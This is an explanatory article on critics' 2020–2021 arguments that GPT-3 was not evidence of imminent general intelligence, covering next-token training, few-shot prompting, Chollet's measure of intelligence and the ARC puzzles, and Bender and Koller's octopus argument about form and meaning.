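# Sceptical readings of GPT-3 as evidence against imminent general intelligence, 2020–2021

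## GPT-3 and the claims its critics disputed

GPT-3 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of text, which the American company OpenAI described in May 2020. It could write passable news stories, answer trivia questions, translate, and produce simple computer code. Some people took it as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near. Definitions of AGI vary, but it roughly means a machine that can learn and do the range of intellectual tasks that people can. Critics variously replied that GPT-3 was fluent without understanding, that it made silly mistakes, that it needed excessive amounts of text, or that building ever bigger language models was the wrong way to pursue AGI. Most of these replies date from 2020 and 2021, when few people outside OpenAI could run the model.

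### How GPT-3 works

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. OpenAI estimates that a token averages about three quarters of an English word. Given "The cat sat on the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, such as 40% to "mat", 20% to "floor" and almost zero to "therefore" (figures invented for illustration). To write an essay, the program picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

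Training applies the same next-token prediction to text that people have already written. Each prediction receives a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the program gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "mat", the penalty is 0.92 for a probability of 40% and 3.22 for a probability of 4%. The training procedure then slightly changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Nobody separately labels the text to show what a cat is or which sentences are true.

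*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2. The design was almost the same as GPT-2's. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words. About 60% of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, after filtering for quality; the rest came from a second collection of web pages, two collections of books, and Wikipedia. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, to isolate the effect of size. The loss, a measure of prediction error, followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in computing power cut it by roughly the same proportion, and GPT-3 stayed close to the trend set by the smaller models.

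Before GPT-3, getting a language model to do a particular task usually meant retraining it on thousands or hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (Brown et al., 2020) described a way to specify the task in the prompt, the text that the model continues. A prompt for translation might contain some English sentences, each followed by its French version, and then one more English sentence. The likeliest continuation is the missing French. The paper called this few-shot learning when the prompt held several examples (typically 10 to 100), one-shot when it held a single example, and zero-shot when it held only an instruction. The model's parameters don't change, so it retains nothing from one prompt to the next. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot, better than systems trained specifically for the task. Across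 many tasks, larger models benefited more from examples.

Brown and colleagues acknowledged that "learning" may be too strong a word for this. GPT-3 might learn a task from the examples, or it might only recognise one it had seen many times in training. They suspected that this varied by task: the model probably worked out how to use an invented word from the examples, but it must have learned French from the training text.

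GPT-3 was also hard to test because its output depended on the prompt. The 2020 model had no special training in following instructions. It continued documents, so it might follow a question with an answer, more questions or a joke, depending on what kind of document the question resembled. In *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020), the developer and artist Arram Sabeti gave the model four slightly different openings for a story, five times each. Sabeti found that small changes in wording could radically alter the quality of the output, and concluded that a failure proves only that the prompt did not work.

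Temperature, the setting for how randomly the model picks its next token, adds another complication. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, "mat" goes from twice as likely as "floor" to four times as likely, and at 0 the program always takes the most probable token. A low setting can cause errors even on questions with a right answer, where it seems the obvious choice, as a participant in the online discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out. If choosing the most probable token at each step leads to a wrong answer, the model will give that answer every time, even where generating several answers at temperature 1 and keeping the one with the highest probability would almost always give the right one. According to the same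 participant, some of the errors then in circulation had arisen this way. The successes in circulation were no more reliable as evidence, since people tended to post the best of several attempts.

### Who could test it

OpenAI opened a private beta of GPT-3 on 11 June 2020 instead of publishing the model. Approved users sent text to the company's computers and received a continuation. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this arrangement: it wanted the income, few others could afford to run so large a model, and it could cut off anyone who misused the service. By September its academic access programme had tens of thousands of applicants, had admitted very few, and was favouring work on fairness and representation. That month OpenAI (2020) also announced a licence for Microsoft to use GPT-3 in Microsoft's products. The waiting list lasted until 18 November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) let developers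 in supported countries sign up directly.

OpenAI's restrictions on access made GPT-3 hard for critics to test. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained that OpenAI had put off their repeated requests for access while granting it to journalists. They had to rely on a colleague who had it to run a small number of prompts. Others used AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3 that gave players less control over how the model chose its words. The philosopher Raphaël Millière, in Nautilus' *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020), found the criteria for access opaque and wondered whether open testing would have been better. Most readers could check neither the critics' small samples nor the early evidence in GPT-3's favour, which came largely from people to whom OpenAI had given access.

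### The summer of 2020

The paper drew little attention at first, as Gwern Branwen complained in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Excitement began in July, when beta users started posting songs, press releases, guitar tabs and a pastiche of Jerome K. Jerome about Twitter, all made with GPT-3. One web developer got the model to write the code for a page layout from the request "a button that looks like a watermelon". Sabeti wrote that playing with GPT-3 "feels like seeing the future".

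*OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) collected these reactions and disagreed with them. It argued that GPT-3's versatility came from excellent engineering, that its worst mistakes showed a total lack of common sense, and that it worked like a vast scrapbook, gluing together snippets from the internet. The article also conceded that nobody quite knew what went on inside the model, so the scrapbook comparison was a guess. It quoted Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders: "The GPT-3 hype is way too much." This gave sceptics only limited support, because Altman was talking about one model. In the same remark he predicted that AI would change the world and called GPT-3 "just a very early glimpse", which someone who expected AGI quite soon could also have said.

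Philosophers disagreed about GPT-3. On 30 July the philosophy site Daily Nous published *Philosophers On GPT-3* (Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, 2020), a collection of nine short essays written at short notice. David Chalmers, known for his work on consciousness, was more open than most. He granted that GPT-3 contained no major new technology and that its training was mindless, but still saw "hints of general intelligence" in the range of things it could do. He was interested in mindless training as a possible path to AGI, because predicting text really well takes some of the capacities of general intelligence. MIT Technology Review had used the word "mindless" to dismiss the model. Chalmers thought human-level AGI was "probably decades away", but that the timelines were shortening.

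Shannon Vallor, who works on the ethics of AI, took nearly the opposite view in the same collection. She described understanding as the lifelong work of maintaining one's picture of the world, and thought that a program that starts afresh with every prompt cannot do it. Carlos Montemayor saw a "long and uncertain way ahead", because human communication depends on shared attention to an environment. Amanda Askell, who worked at OpenAI and co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, described how the model had picked up a rule of a language she had invented. She had begun to doubt that one can cleanly separate generalising to a new task from recombining old material. One reader objected in the comments that several contributors called the model mindless without much argument, even though the network builds many layers of internal representation for every word it processes.

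The argument that GPT-3 was a sign of AGI relied more on the trend in performance than on the model itself. Performance had kept improving with model size at about the forecast rate, and few-shot learning had emerged without anyone designing it, so a larger model might acquire further abilities in the same way. Branwen added that GPT-3 was expensive for a research project but cheap by the standards of governments and armies, so much larger models were affordable.

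Some people expected this to happen soon. In *Are we in an AI overhang*, Andy Jones (2020) expected GPT-3 to set off projects a hundred times larger at Google, Facebook and elsewhere, "with timelines measured in months". Nine months later, Jones called the post "shrill" and said events had fallen well short of it, though he still thought far larger budgets were possible.

### Five objections and what each one assumes

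The sceptical case rests on five claims: GPT-3 does not understand; it is unreliable; it has skill but learns inefficiently; it needs far more data than a person does; and scaling, which means adding parameters, data and computing power while keeping the method the same, is the wrong route. All five could be true even if AGI were near. Almost nobody in 2020 thought that GPT-3 was AGI. Askell said plainly that it was not, and even Branwen called it an idiot savant of text. A critic who argues from "GPT-3 lacks something that AGI needs" to "AGI is not near" must also claim that the systems of the next several years will lack it too, whether they are larger versions of GPT-3 or something else.

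Vallor came closest to saying this outright. GPT-3 fails to be intelligent, she wrote, "as will its next, more powerful version", since nothing in its design does the work of understanding. She also claimed that intelligence breaks down in practice without understanding, a second premise that the argument requires. If a program could do all intellectual work without understanding any of it, the objection might be correct as philosophy but would be no evidence about when general intelligence might arrive. She allowed that a mechanism quite unlike an animal's could in principle do the work of understanding, which leaves open how soon someone might build one.

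The argument from unreliability also needs the premise that larger models will keep making these errors. Marcus and Davis offered some evidence for it. GPT-2 had failed at physical, social and psychological reasoning, and they found that GPT-3 failed at the same things. In their view, a hundred times more input data had helped "only a bit". In fact, the number of parameters grew about a hundredfold, while the text grew from some 40 gigabytes to about 570 gigabytes of filtered web pages, plus books and Wikipedia. Their argument does address the trend, but it compares only two models, and its evidence about GPT-3 comes from a handful of prompts.

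The complaint about inefficient learning comes from a distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire new ones. A model may do a task well because its training contained ten thousand similar cases, yet fail at a new kind of task. This counts against AGI only if the work in question keeps producing tasks that no training set could cover in advance. Otherwise, a model that learns inefficiently might still suffice with enough training. OpenAI was itself unsure whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the few examples it is given or recognises one from its training, which bears directly on this distinction.

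Brown and colleagues themselves acknowledged that GPT-3 is trained on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. They distinguished this from the number of examples the trained model needs for a new task, which may be one or none. A forecaster who cites the amount of training text as evidence against imminent AGI must also show that text or money will run out before the models are good enough. A scientist studying how children learn language can find the same fact decisive regardless of when AGI arrives.

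The objection to scaling is the only one of the five that is directly about future systems, and OpenAI's researchers partly agreed with it too. They warned in their paper that scaling up pure prediction is "likely to hit limits", because the training treats every token as equally important, useful assistants need to act towards goals as well as predict, and the model has no contact with video or the physical world. But they also listed possible remedies, including learning from human judgements, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adding images. Chalmers likewise thought that language models might be combined with other mechanisms to overcome their limits. So the claim that scaling alone will fail implies that general intelligence is distant only if one also believes that the missing pieces are hard to find or cannot be added to a language model.

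Many of the critics made no forecast of when AGI would arrive. In the Daily Nous collection, Zimmermann and colleagues wrote about bias and justice, the regulation of bots, online conversation and machine-made art, and their arguments did not depend on how soon AGI might come. Of the collection's nine philosophers, only Chalmers gave even a rough date for it. Millière, writing in Nautilus, worried about a flood of text produced without regard for truth, and said that whether GPT-3 understands depends largely on how demanding a definition of understanding one uses. Marcus and Davis did discuss AGI, which they described as a machine that reasons broadly, much as humans do, without training for every specific task. On whether GPT-3 was an important step towards it, they wrote "We doubt it", but they did not predict a year for its arrival.

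## Skill versus learning efficiency: Chollet's definition applied to GPT-3 (2019–2020)

The complaint that GPT-3 has skill but learns inefficiently relies on François Chollet's definition of intelligence. Chollet, a researcher at Google, set it out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* in November 2019, shortly before GPT-3 appeared. AI researchers usually treated a machine's skill at a task, such as chess, as a measure of its intelligence. Chollet argued that they should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

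### Why skill can mislead

Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because a strong player had to learn the game in a limited time and could probably have learned something else instead. The same skill is much weaker evidence in a machine, because the programmers may have written their own knowledge of chess into the code or trained the machine on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. Chollet argues that with enough prior knowledge or training data, developers can get a machine to almost any level of skill on a fixed task, and it may still be unable to learn anything else. At the extreme, a table listing the right answer to every possible question would have perfect skill and no ability to learn.

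This objection applies to much of what impressed people about GPT-3. It did well on trivia questions, for example, but many of the answers were in its training text.

### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks, with respect to priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. With most of the subscripts removed, his formula is:

intelligence = average, over all tasks in the scope, of *ω* · *θ* · Σ [ *p*(*C*) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

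The scope is the set of tasks on which one wants to judge the system. Several of the other terms use algorithmic complexity, *H*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. For each task, let *S* be the shortest program that does the task well enough. *H*(*S*) is the amount of information in that program, and *H*(*S* | *X*) is the amount still missing if one already has *X*.

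- *θ* is the level of skill that counts as good enough. *ω* is a weight that puts different tasks on one scale and reflects how much each matters.
- *C* is a curriculum, meaning the whole sequence of situations and feedback from which the system learns, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The sum covers only curricula after which the system reaches *θ*, so a system that gets there half the time earns about half the credit.
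- *P*, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system holds before training: [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | untrained system)] / *H*(*S*).
- *E*, for experience, is the share that it receives during training. At each step one takes *H*(*S* | system) − *H*(*S* | system, new data), then adds up the steps and divides by *H*(*S*). Irrelevant data, or data the system has already absorbed, add nothing.
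- *GD*, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that the training situations leave open. It equals *H*(*S* | *S′*) / *H*(*S*), where *S′* is the shortest program that handles all the training situations perfectly. If *S′* already solves the whole task, *GD* is zero.

Suppose two programs learn an invented card game until they choose the right move 90% of the time, so *θ* is 0.9. Both reach this level every time, and *ω* is 1. A solution contains 1,000 bits, and each program starts with 200 of them, so *P* is 0.2 for both. The first program picks up another 200 relevant bits from 50 games (*E* = 0.2), and the second picks up 700 from 5,000 games (*E* = 0.7). If *GD* is 0.5 for both, the first scores 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.4, or 1.125, and the second scores 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.5. By Chollet's definition, the first program is more than twice as intelligent as the second, although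 they are equally skilled.

The real gap would probably be wider. The second program's 5,000 games cover nearly every situation that can arise, so its *GD* might be only 0.1. That would lower its score to 0.1, less than a tenth of the first program's.

When this definition is applied to GPT-3, the training text counts as experience if the system under test is the untrained network. If the system is instead the finished model reading a prompt, whatever it learned from that text counts as a prior. Either way, the information is in the denominator and lowers the score. But nobody can compute the score, because there is no general procedure for computing algorithmic complexity. The formula specifies what a fair comparison would have to hold constant, but Chollet needed a separate test to make such a comparison in practice.

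Some readers have doubted the definition itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning new skills efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Kevin Lacker, in *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), thought priors were an awkward way to summarise what someone believes, and doubted that the human mind uses them at all. Neither objection does much to strengthen the case for GPT-3, because someone can reject the formula and still agree that a trivia score is little evidence of how a system would handle something new.

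### The ARC puzzles

Chollet published his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI), with the paper. It resembles the pattern puzzles in IQ tests. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, in which the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and must draw its output cell by cell. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The answer must be exactly right, and the 2019 rules allowed three attempts, while later contests allowed two.

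One of the puzzles consists of black grids with a few isolated coloured dots. In the answers, all the dots are still in place, but each red dot now has four yellow cells touching its corners, and each blue dot has four orange cells touching its sides. Dots of other colours are unchanged. A solver might first guess that every dot gets four cells around it, then drop the idea after noticing a dot that got none. The rule that fits all the examples is that a dot's colour determines which cells, if any, are added around it, and the solver then applies this rule to the new grid.

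This takes some sense of what counts as an object, what "next to" means, and how to match a pattern to a colour, but no vocabulary or facts about the world. Chollet limited the required knowledge to such basics, following the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's work on "core knowledge", which people have at birth or acquire very early. He lists objects and their simple physics, the pursuit of goals, small numbers and counting, and basic geometry. He intended people and machines to have the same priors, so that a difference in scores would reflect a difference in learning.

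To limit experience as well, Chollet gave each task its own rule and kept some tasks secret. Of the 1,000 tasks he made, 400 are fairly easy and serve for practice, 400 are harder but also public, and 200 are hidden. The hidden tasks have to be new to the developers as well as to the machine, because a developer who knew them could program the answers.

People find the puzzles easy, though the early evidence for this was thin. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people who tried the original hidden tasks scored 97% and 98%. Researchers at New York University later gave each of the 400 harder public tasks to ten online workers, and 99% of the tasks were solved by at least one worker. This shows that almost every puzzle can be solved by someone, but it doesn't show that an ordinary person would score 99%.

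Chollet's 2019 paper listed several weaknesses of ARC. The benchmark does not measure how much generalisation each task demands, so it leaves out a central term of his formula. The tasks might be less varied than he hoped, and nobody had shown that a high score predicts success at anything else.

### What GPT-3 and the contest winner scored

Chollet and colleagues report that GPT-3, when prompted directly, scored 0% on the 400 harder public ARC tasks. An ARC task has the same form as a few-shot prompt, so GPT-3 appears to have failed at the few-shot learning for which OpenAI had praised it.

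Some of the failure may come from the format. GPT-3 receives a grid as rows of text, so a cell and the one directly below it can be many tokens apart. It could also take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. A task with three example pairs and a test grid has seven grids, or 2,800 cells if each grid is 20 by 20, which would not fit. But many of the puzzles are much smaller and would have fitted, and GPT-3 got those wrong too.

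The first public contest, held in 2020 on the data-science competition site Kaggle, had 100 hidden tasks. The winner solved about a fifth of them. Chollet and colleagues put the top score at 20.6%, and Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark* counts 21 tasks. The organisers had reportedly been confident that nobody would reach 20. No entry based on deep learning, the family of methods that includes GPT-3, scored above 1%.

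The winning program, by an entrant called icecuber, used brute force, trying huge numbers of combinations of simple grid operations until one reproduced the examples. Few people would call it more generally intelligent than GPT-3, which could write a passable news story. Chollet said that entrants were partly exploiting flaws in ARC, by guessing what kinds of puzzle the hidden set contained and preparing for them. By his argument, some of that 20% was skill that came from the programmers' knowledge.

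Together, the 2020 ARC entries solved 49% of the hidden tasks, more than any single entry did. ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the contests, concluded that a large fraction of the puzzles could be solved by brute force. A low score on ARC is still fairly good evidence that a system cannot work out unfamiliar rules of this kind, at least in this format, but a middling score is harder to interpret because it could come from brute force.

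### Chollet on GPT-3

Chollet gave his opinion of GPT-3 that August in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *François Chollet* (2020). He was interested in the idea that it might learn a new task from a few examples. He said this would be novel and worth investigating if true, but he was "not entirely convinced". Given how much text the model had been trained on, he thought it very likely that GPT-3 was matching each supposedly new task to one in its training data.

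His other criticism was that GPT-3's text only had to be plausible, not true or even consistent, so one could get contradictory answers by asking the same question in two ways. He expected larger versions to produce more plausible text with the same flaw. He also thought they would run short of training data before computing power, since OpenAI was already using much of the web and could not easily find a hundred times more.

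He still thought a large associative memory might be a significant part of intelligence, and he suggested using models like GPT-3 as a store of concepts and common sense, with explicit reasoning programs on top.

### Does the prompt teach the model anything?

An obvious reply is that few-shot learning is exactly what Chollet asks for. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, by Branwen, made this case by arguing that GPT-2 had learned some common language tasks, whereas GPT-3 had learned how to learn new ones. On this view, the training text is more like the evolution and schooling that people also benefit from than like practice at the task.

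Whether the reply works depends on whether GPT-3 learns a task from the examples or only recognises it, which Brown and colleagues left open. They had some evidence of learning. When they put random punctuation and spaces between the letters of a word and asked GPT-3 to recover it, the model succeeded 8.3% of the time from an instruction alone and 67.2% with examples. They thought it appeared to learn such tasks from the prompt, since the tasks were too artificial to be common in the training text. But the examples may only have clarified a vague request. When the letters were reversed, which is a simple rule, GPT-3 got fewer than 1% right even with examples, partly because it reads tokens instead of single letters.

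In a neater experiment, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave a dozen models, including GPT-3, examples with random labels. A normal prompt might contain film reviews, each correctly labelled "positive" or "negative". With random labels, a glowing review was as likely to be labelled "negative" as "positive", so the examples contained no information about which reviews deserved which label. Accuracy usually fell by less than five percentage points. Other features of the examples did matter, including the set of possible labels, the kind of text and the layout.

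This fits Chollet's suspicion well. The models apparently recognised the task as sorting reviews by sentiment, which they could already do, and did not use the labels to learn how to do it. But all the tasks were of familiar kinds, where a model can do well without learning anything from the labels, so the result doesn't show what happens when it has to learn from them.

Later experiments reversed the labels, so that every good review was "negative" and every bad one "positive". A model that only recognises the task will go on giving the usual answers. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that small models did roughly that, while large ones could follow the reversed examples against their earlier training. Jane Pan and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tested recognising a task and learning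 one separately, using models that again included GPT-3's family. They used random labels to test recognition, and arbitrary symbols in place of the usual labels to test learning. Larger models and more examples improved learning but not recognition.

So the prompt does both things, and Chollet was too sceptical if he meant that models learn nothing new from it. A participant in the discussion of *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) made the more modest claim that language models do "at least some useful learning" from their prompts.

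It is still learning of a limited sort. A model that learns to call good reviews "negative" already knows what a good review is, and only has to learn that the labels are swapped. In Chollet's formula, its priors contain almost the whole solution, so it can learn very quickly from the prompt without being rated as very intelligent. The ARC puzzle with the coloured dots requires more, because the solver has to find the rule as well as the labels, and GPT-3 scored zero there.

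### What this implies about timelines

Inefficient learning is less of a handicap for a machine than for a person. Each accountant has to learn accounting separately, but a company that has trained one model to do it can run thousands of copies. Someone who defines AGI by the range of jobs a machine can do might therefore expect it soon, even if the machine learns inefficiently, as long as training can cover those jobs. Someone who uses Chollet's definition could agree with them on every fact about the machine and still consider it a long way from AGI.

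GPT-3's score of zero is also a poor guide to the rate of progress, because it does not show how close the model came to the right answers, and a single model cannot show a trend. In the experiments with reversed and arbitrary labels, larger models learned more from their prompts, a trend that favours the optimists.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Chollet predicted that machines would take a while to match people on ARC, and that by then AI would probably be close to human level in general fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems without relying on learned knowledge. He gave no year. The second half of the forecast has become awkward for him. OpenAI's o3 later scored 87.5% on ARC in the costly configuration described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, but Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) still held in *ARC Prize 2025* that AGI needed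 new ideas.

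## Can meaning be learned from text alone? Bender and Koller's argument (July 2020)

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that no amount of text could teach a language model what the text means. Chollet, by contrast, complained that these models learn too little from the large amount of text they are given. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller is a computational linguist at Saarland University. They presented the paper in July 2020 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where it won a prize for the best paper on the conference's theme.

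Readers soon applied the argument to GPT-3, but Bender and Koller had tested its predecessor, GPT-2, in December 2019. They objected to researchers who wrote that such models "understand" or "comprehend" language.

Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They called the language models of the time "not nearly-there solutions" to human-like understanding, but gave no forecast of when a machine might achieve it. They also thought that language models might well become important components of a system that did.

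### The premises

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a text file, or the movements of a speaker's mouth or a signer's hands. They define meaning as the relation between a form and what someone intends to communicate with it. People speak to inform, to request something or just to be sociable, and these communicative intents concern things outside language. Those things may be physical, like a window someone wants open, or abstract, like a bank account or an imaginary world.

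Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent that *e* can evoke. Understanding *e* means recovering *i* from it.

One expression can serve many intents. "It's cold in here" may be a remark about the weather or a request to shut the window. Linguists call the part of meaning that stays the same wherever people use an expression its conventional meaning. In a language such as English, a second relation, *C* ⊆ *E* × *S*, links expressions to their conventional meanings *s*. The speaker picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits the intent. The listener reconstructs that meaning, then uses the situation and guesses about the speaker's mind to work out the intent. In one of Bender and Koller's examples, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", and the listener must infer that this means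 putting a hand inside the coat.

With these definitions, the argument goes as follows:

1. Both relations, *M* and *C*, connect expressions to something outside language. This holds for conventional meanings too, because it must be possible to interpret them, for example by checking whether a sentence is true of some situation.
2. A language model is a system trained only to predict strings of text.
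3. Its training data therefore contain expressions, but no intents and none of the things that the expressions are about.
4. Data that show only one side of a relation do not contain enough signal to learn the relation.
5. So a language model cannot learn *M* or *C*, whatever its design and however much text it gets.

Most of the disagreement is over the fourth premise. Bender and Koller accept that text is far from random and that people's intents are a large part of why the words come in the order they do. They call text a projection of intents into linguistic forms. But they think it is hopeless to reconstruct the intents from the forms alone, without some way to form and test guesses about them.

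The conclusion also covers both whether a model's words have any connection to the world and whether the model can behave as if they did. A comparison with the philosopher John Searle's 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment shows the difference. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions perfectly by following rules, and argued that no understanding takes place. He took the perfect answers for granted, whereas Bender and Koller doubt that a system could learn to give them from text alone, and say that it would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test".

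### The octopus

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands. They find telegraphs that earlier visitors left behind, connected by an underwater cable, and begin sending each other messages. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot visit or see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time it learns to predict B's replies accurately, and it notices that some words turn up in similar contexts. But because it has never seen the things A and B are talking about, it could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

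The octopus gets lonely, cuts the cable, and answers A's messages as if it were B. Bender and Koller think it might fool A as long as the conversation is small talk. People exchange such messages mainly to keep each other company, so a reply only has to be coherent.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed building instructions, and asks how building it went and what B would improve. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it notices that the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails. B often replied to those with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends the same reply. A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say that A alone has given the reply its meaning.

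Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. A useful answer requires some inventiveness and knowledge of what sticks and bears are like. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail the test here, except that the bear eats A before she notices the deception.

The story appeals partly because it limits what the octopus can do. Although the octopus is hyper-intelligent, it responds to the message about the catapult by matching the wording to old messages. A cleverer octopus might have inferred from years of talk about ropes that they stretch, snap and hold knots. The dispute is over whether it could, so the story illustrates the fourth premise without proving it.

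### Java, photographs and children

Two further examples set aside the octopus's cleverness and concern only the training data. In the first, someone trains a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The training data includes the code but not what any program does when it runs. A Java program's meaning is easy to define as the function that turns its inputs into its outputs. The tester then gives the model a program and asks for its output.

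In the second, a model trains on English text and, separately, on a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. The tester shows it a picture and asks, "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?"

Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous and designed them that way. A system that knows what Java means can run Java code, and one that knows English can answer questions about a picture. The tests are unfair because the training data lack what Bender and Koller call meaning, which the system would need to pass.

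Bender and Koller also answer the common claim that children learn a language just by listening to it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Babies in English-speaking families learned to tell apart some Mandarin sounds after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television. Toddlers aged 18 to 20 months learned a new word from someone who was attending to the same object as they were, but not from a speaker behind a screen. These findings are good evidence about how children learn but weaker evidence about machines, which might learn in a way no child could, from far more words than any child hears.

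### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 did with the bear

Bender and Koller tried GPT-2 in the role of the octopus. In an online demonstration, they typed A's plea for help with the bear and the sticks, and GPT-2 replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They then gave a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, about half the size of the largest one, a more helpful opening. A man called Robinson shouts that a bear is chasing him and that he has only sticks, and a survivalist begins, "Here's what you can do." An appendix prints the first five continuations, without any selection:

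- punch the bear with one stick, run to the store and wait until the bear has gone;
- go back to civilisation, take your gun, pick up some sticks and try to kill the bear;
- place the sticks over your head, so that your heart stops and you feel no fear;
- "#YouCanDoIt", followed by a news item about the police finding a small grizzly;
- strap the sticks to your chest and run away.

Prompts with other characters produced worse results. With Crocodile Dundee in place of the survivalist, for example, the advice was to "hug it and die". Bender and Koller thought that GPT-2 had learned which words tend to occur near bears and sticks, but that its advice was useless because it had not learned what the words meant.

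A second appendix reports five GPT-2 continuations of "Three plus five equals". Four gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no answer. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

Within weeks, the blogger Gwern Branwen, who had argued that larger models would keep improving, tried several of Bender and Koller's prompts on GPT-3. Julian Michael (2020) reports the results in *To Dissect an Octopus*, a long analysis of the debate. GPT-3 answered the arithmetic questions correctly and, with some coaxing, produced reasonable-sounding advice about the bear.

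The effect of this on the argument is disputed. Bender wrote in the conference's online chat that the point had always been what the octopus's input lacked, not whether the octopus could fool A. Michael agrees that the story is an illustration. Even if systems trained on form must fail some test, they need not fail this one. He adds that recalling a park service's advice on bears is very different from inventing a weapon under pressure, and that GPT-3 needed coaxing, which made it of little use in an emergency.

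The need for coaxing is weaker evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge than it looks. The octopus spent years learning to reply as B would, which is what the test requires. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned to continue documents, and a cry for help about a bear may well be the start of a comic story. A model could have the relevant knowledge and still continue the story. Sabeti's trials with story openings showed how much depends on the prompt. Gwern Branwen likewise reported that GPT-3's arithmetic improved enormously when the numbers had commas, because the commas changed how the program split them into tokens.

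Still, Bender and Koller offered GPT-2's bad answers as a sign that it lacked meaning, so GPT-3's better answers have to count as some evidence against their view. Its answers to sums matter more than its answers about the bear. Bender and Koller described arithmetic as an external world into which one has to interpret language, and wrongly predicted that no pure language model could manage even a simple sum. Their claim that a model's words have no connection to the world survives, since no answer in text could refute it. But GPT-2's failures were a poor guide to what larger language models would be unable to do.

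The claim that some test will always expose the system is also very hard to refute. Koller wrote in the chat that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" such a system's failure to learn meaning. A system could pass any number of tests without refuting this, because the claim is only that it will fail some test at some time. When OpenAI asked people to tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Bender replied to Michael that human abilities "extend far beyond generating journalistic prose", which is true but would still be true if GPT-3 passed the next test.

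GPT-3's fluent answers are awkward evidence for either side, as a trial by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson shows. In *On form versus meaning*, Aaronson (2022) posted an essay that GPT-3 had written when asked to prove that a system trained on form can never learn meaning. At a reader's suggestion, he then asked it to prove the opposite, and it complied. One commenter attributed the performance to the amount of writing on the subject in the training data, and another saw some rudimentary understanding in it. Aaronson thought that GPT-3 still could not pass an unrestricted Turing test, apparently because it had no explicit model of the world outside text, but that it had shown "how astonishingly far one can get" without one.

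### Traces of the world in text

The most direct reply to the fourth premise is that text contains clues to what it is about. Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that check whether other code works. A test might require that a function called *double* return 8 when given 4. Programmers usually correct code that fails its tests, so most tests on GitHub correctly describe what the code does. A model that could predict the "8" in every test of this kind would in effect be running the code.

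Bender and Koller answered this objection in the paper. They agreed that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from unit tests, but said that its developers would first have to equip it to identify and interpret the tests. It would then have partial grounding, meaning some connection between the code and what the code does, in addition to form. In slides for the University of Washington's 2023 course *Neural language models*, Bender restated the Java example with the condition that the model has "no understanding of what unit tests mean".

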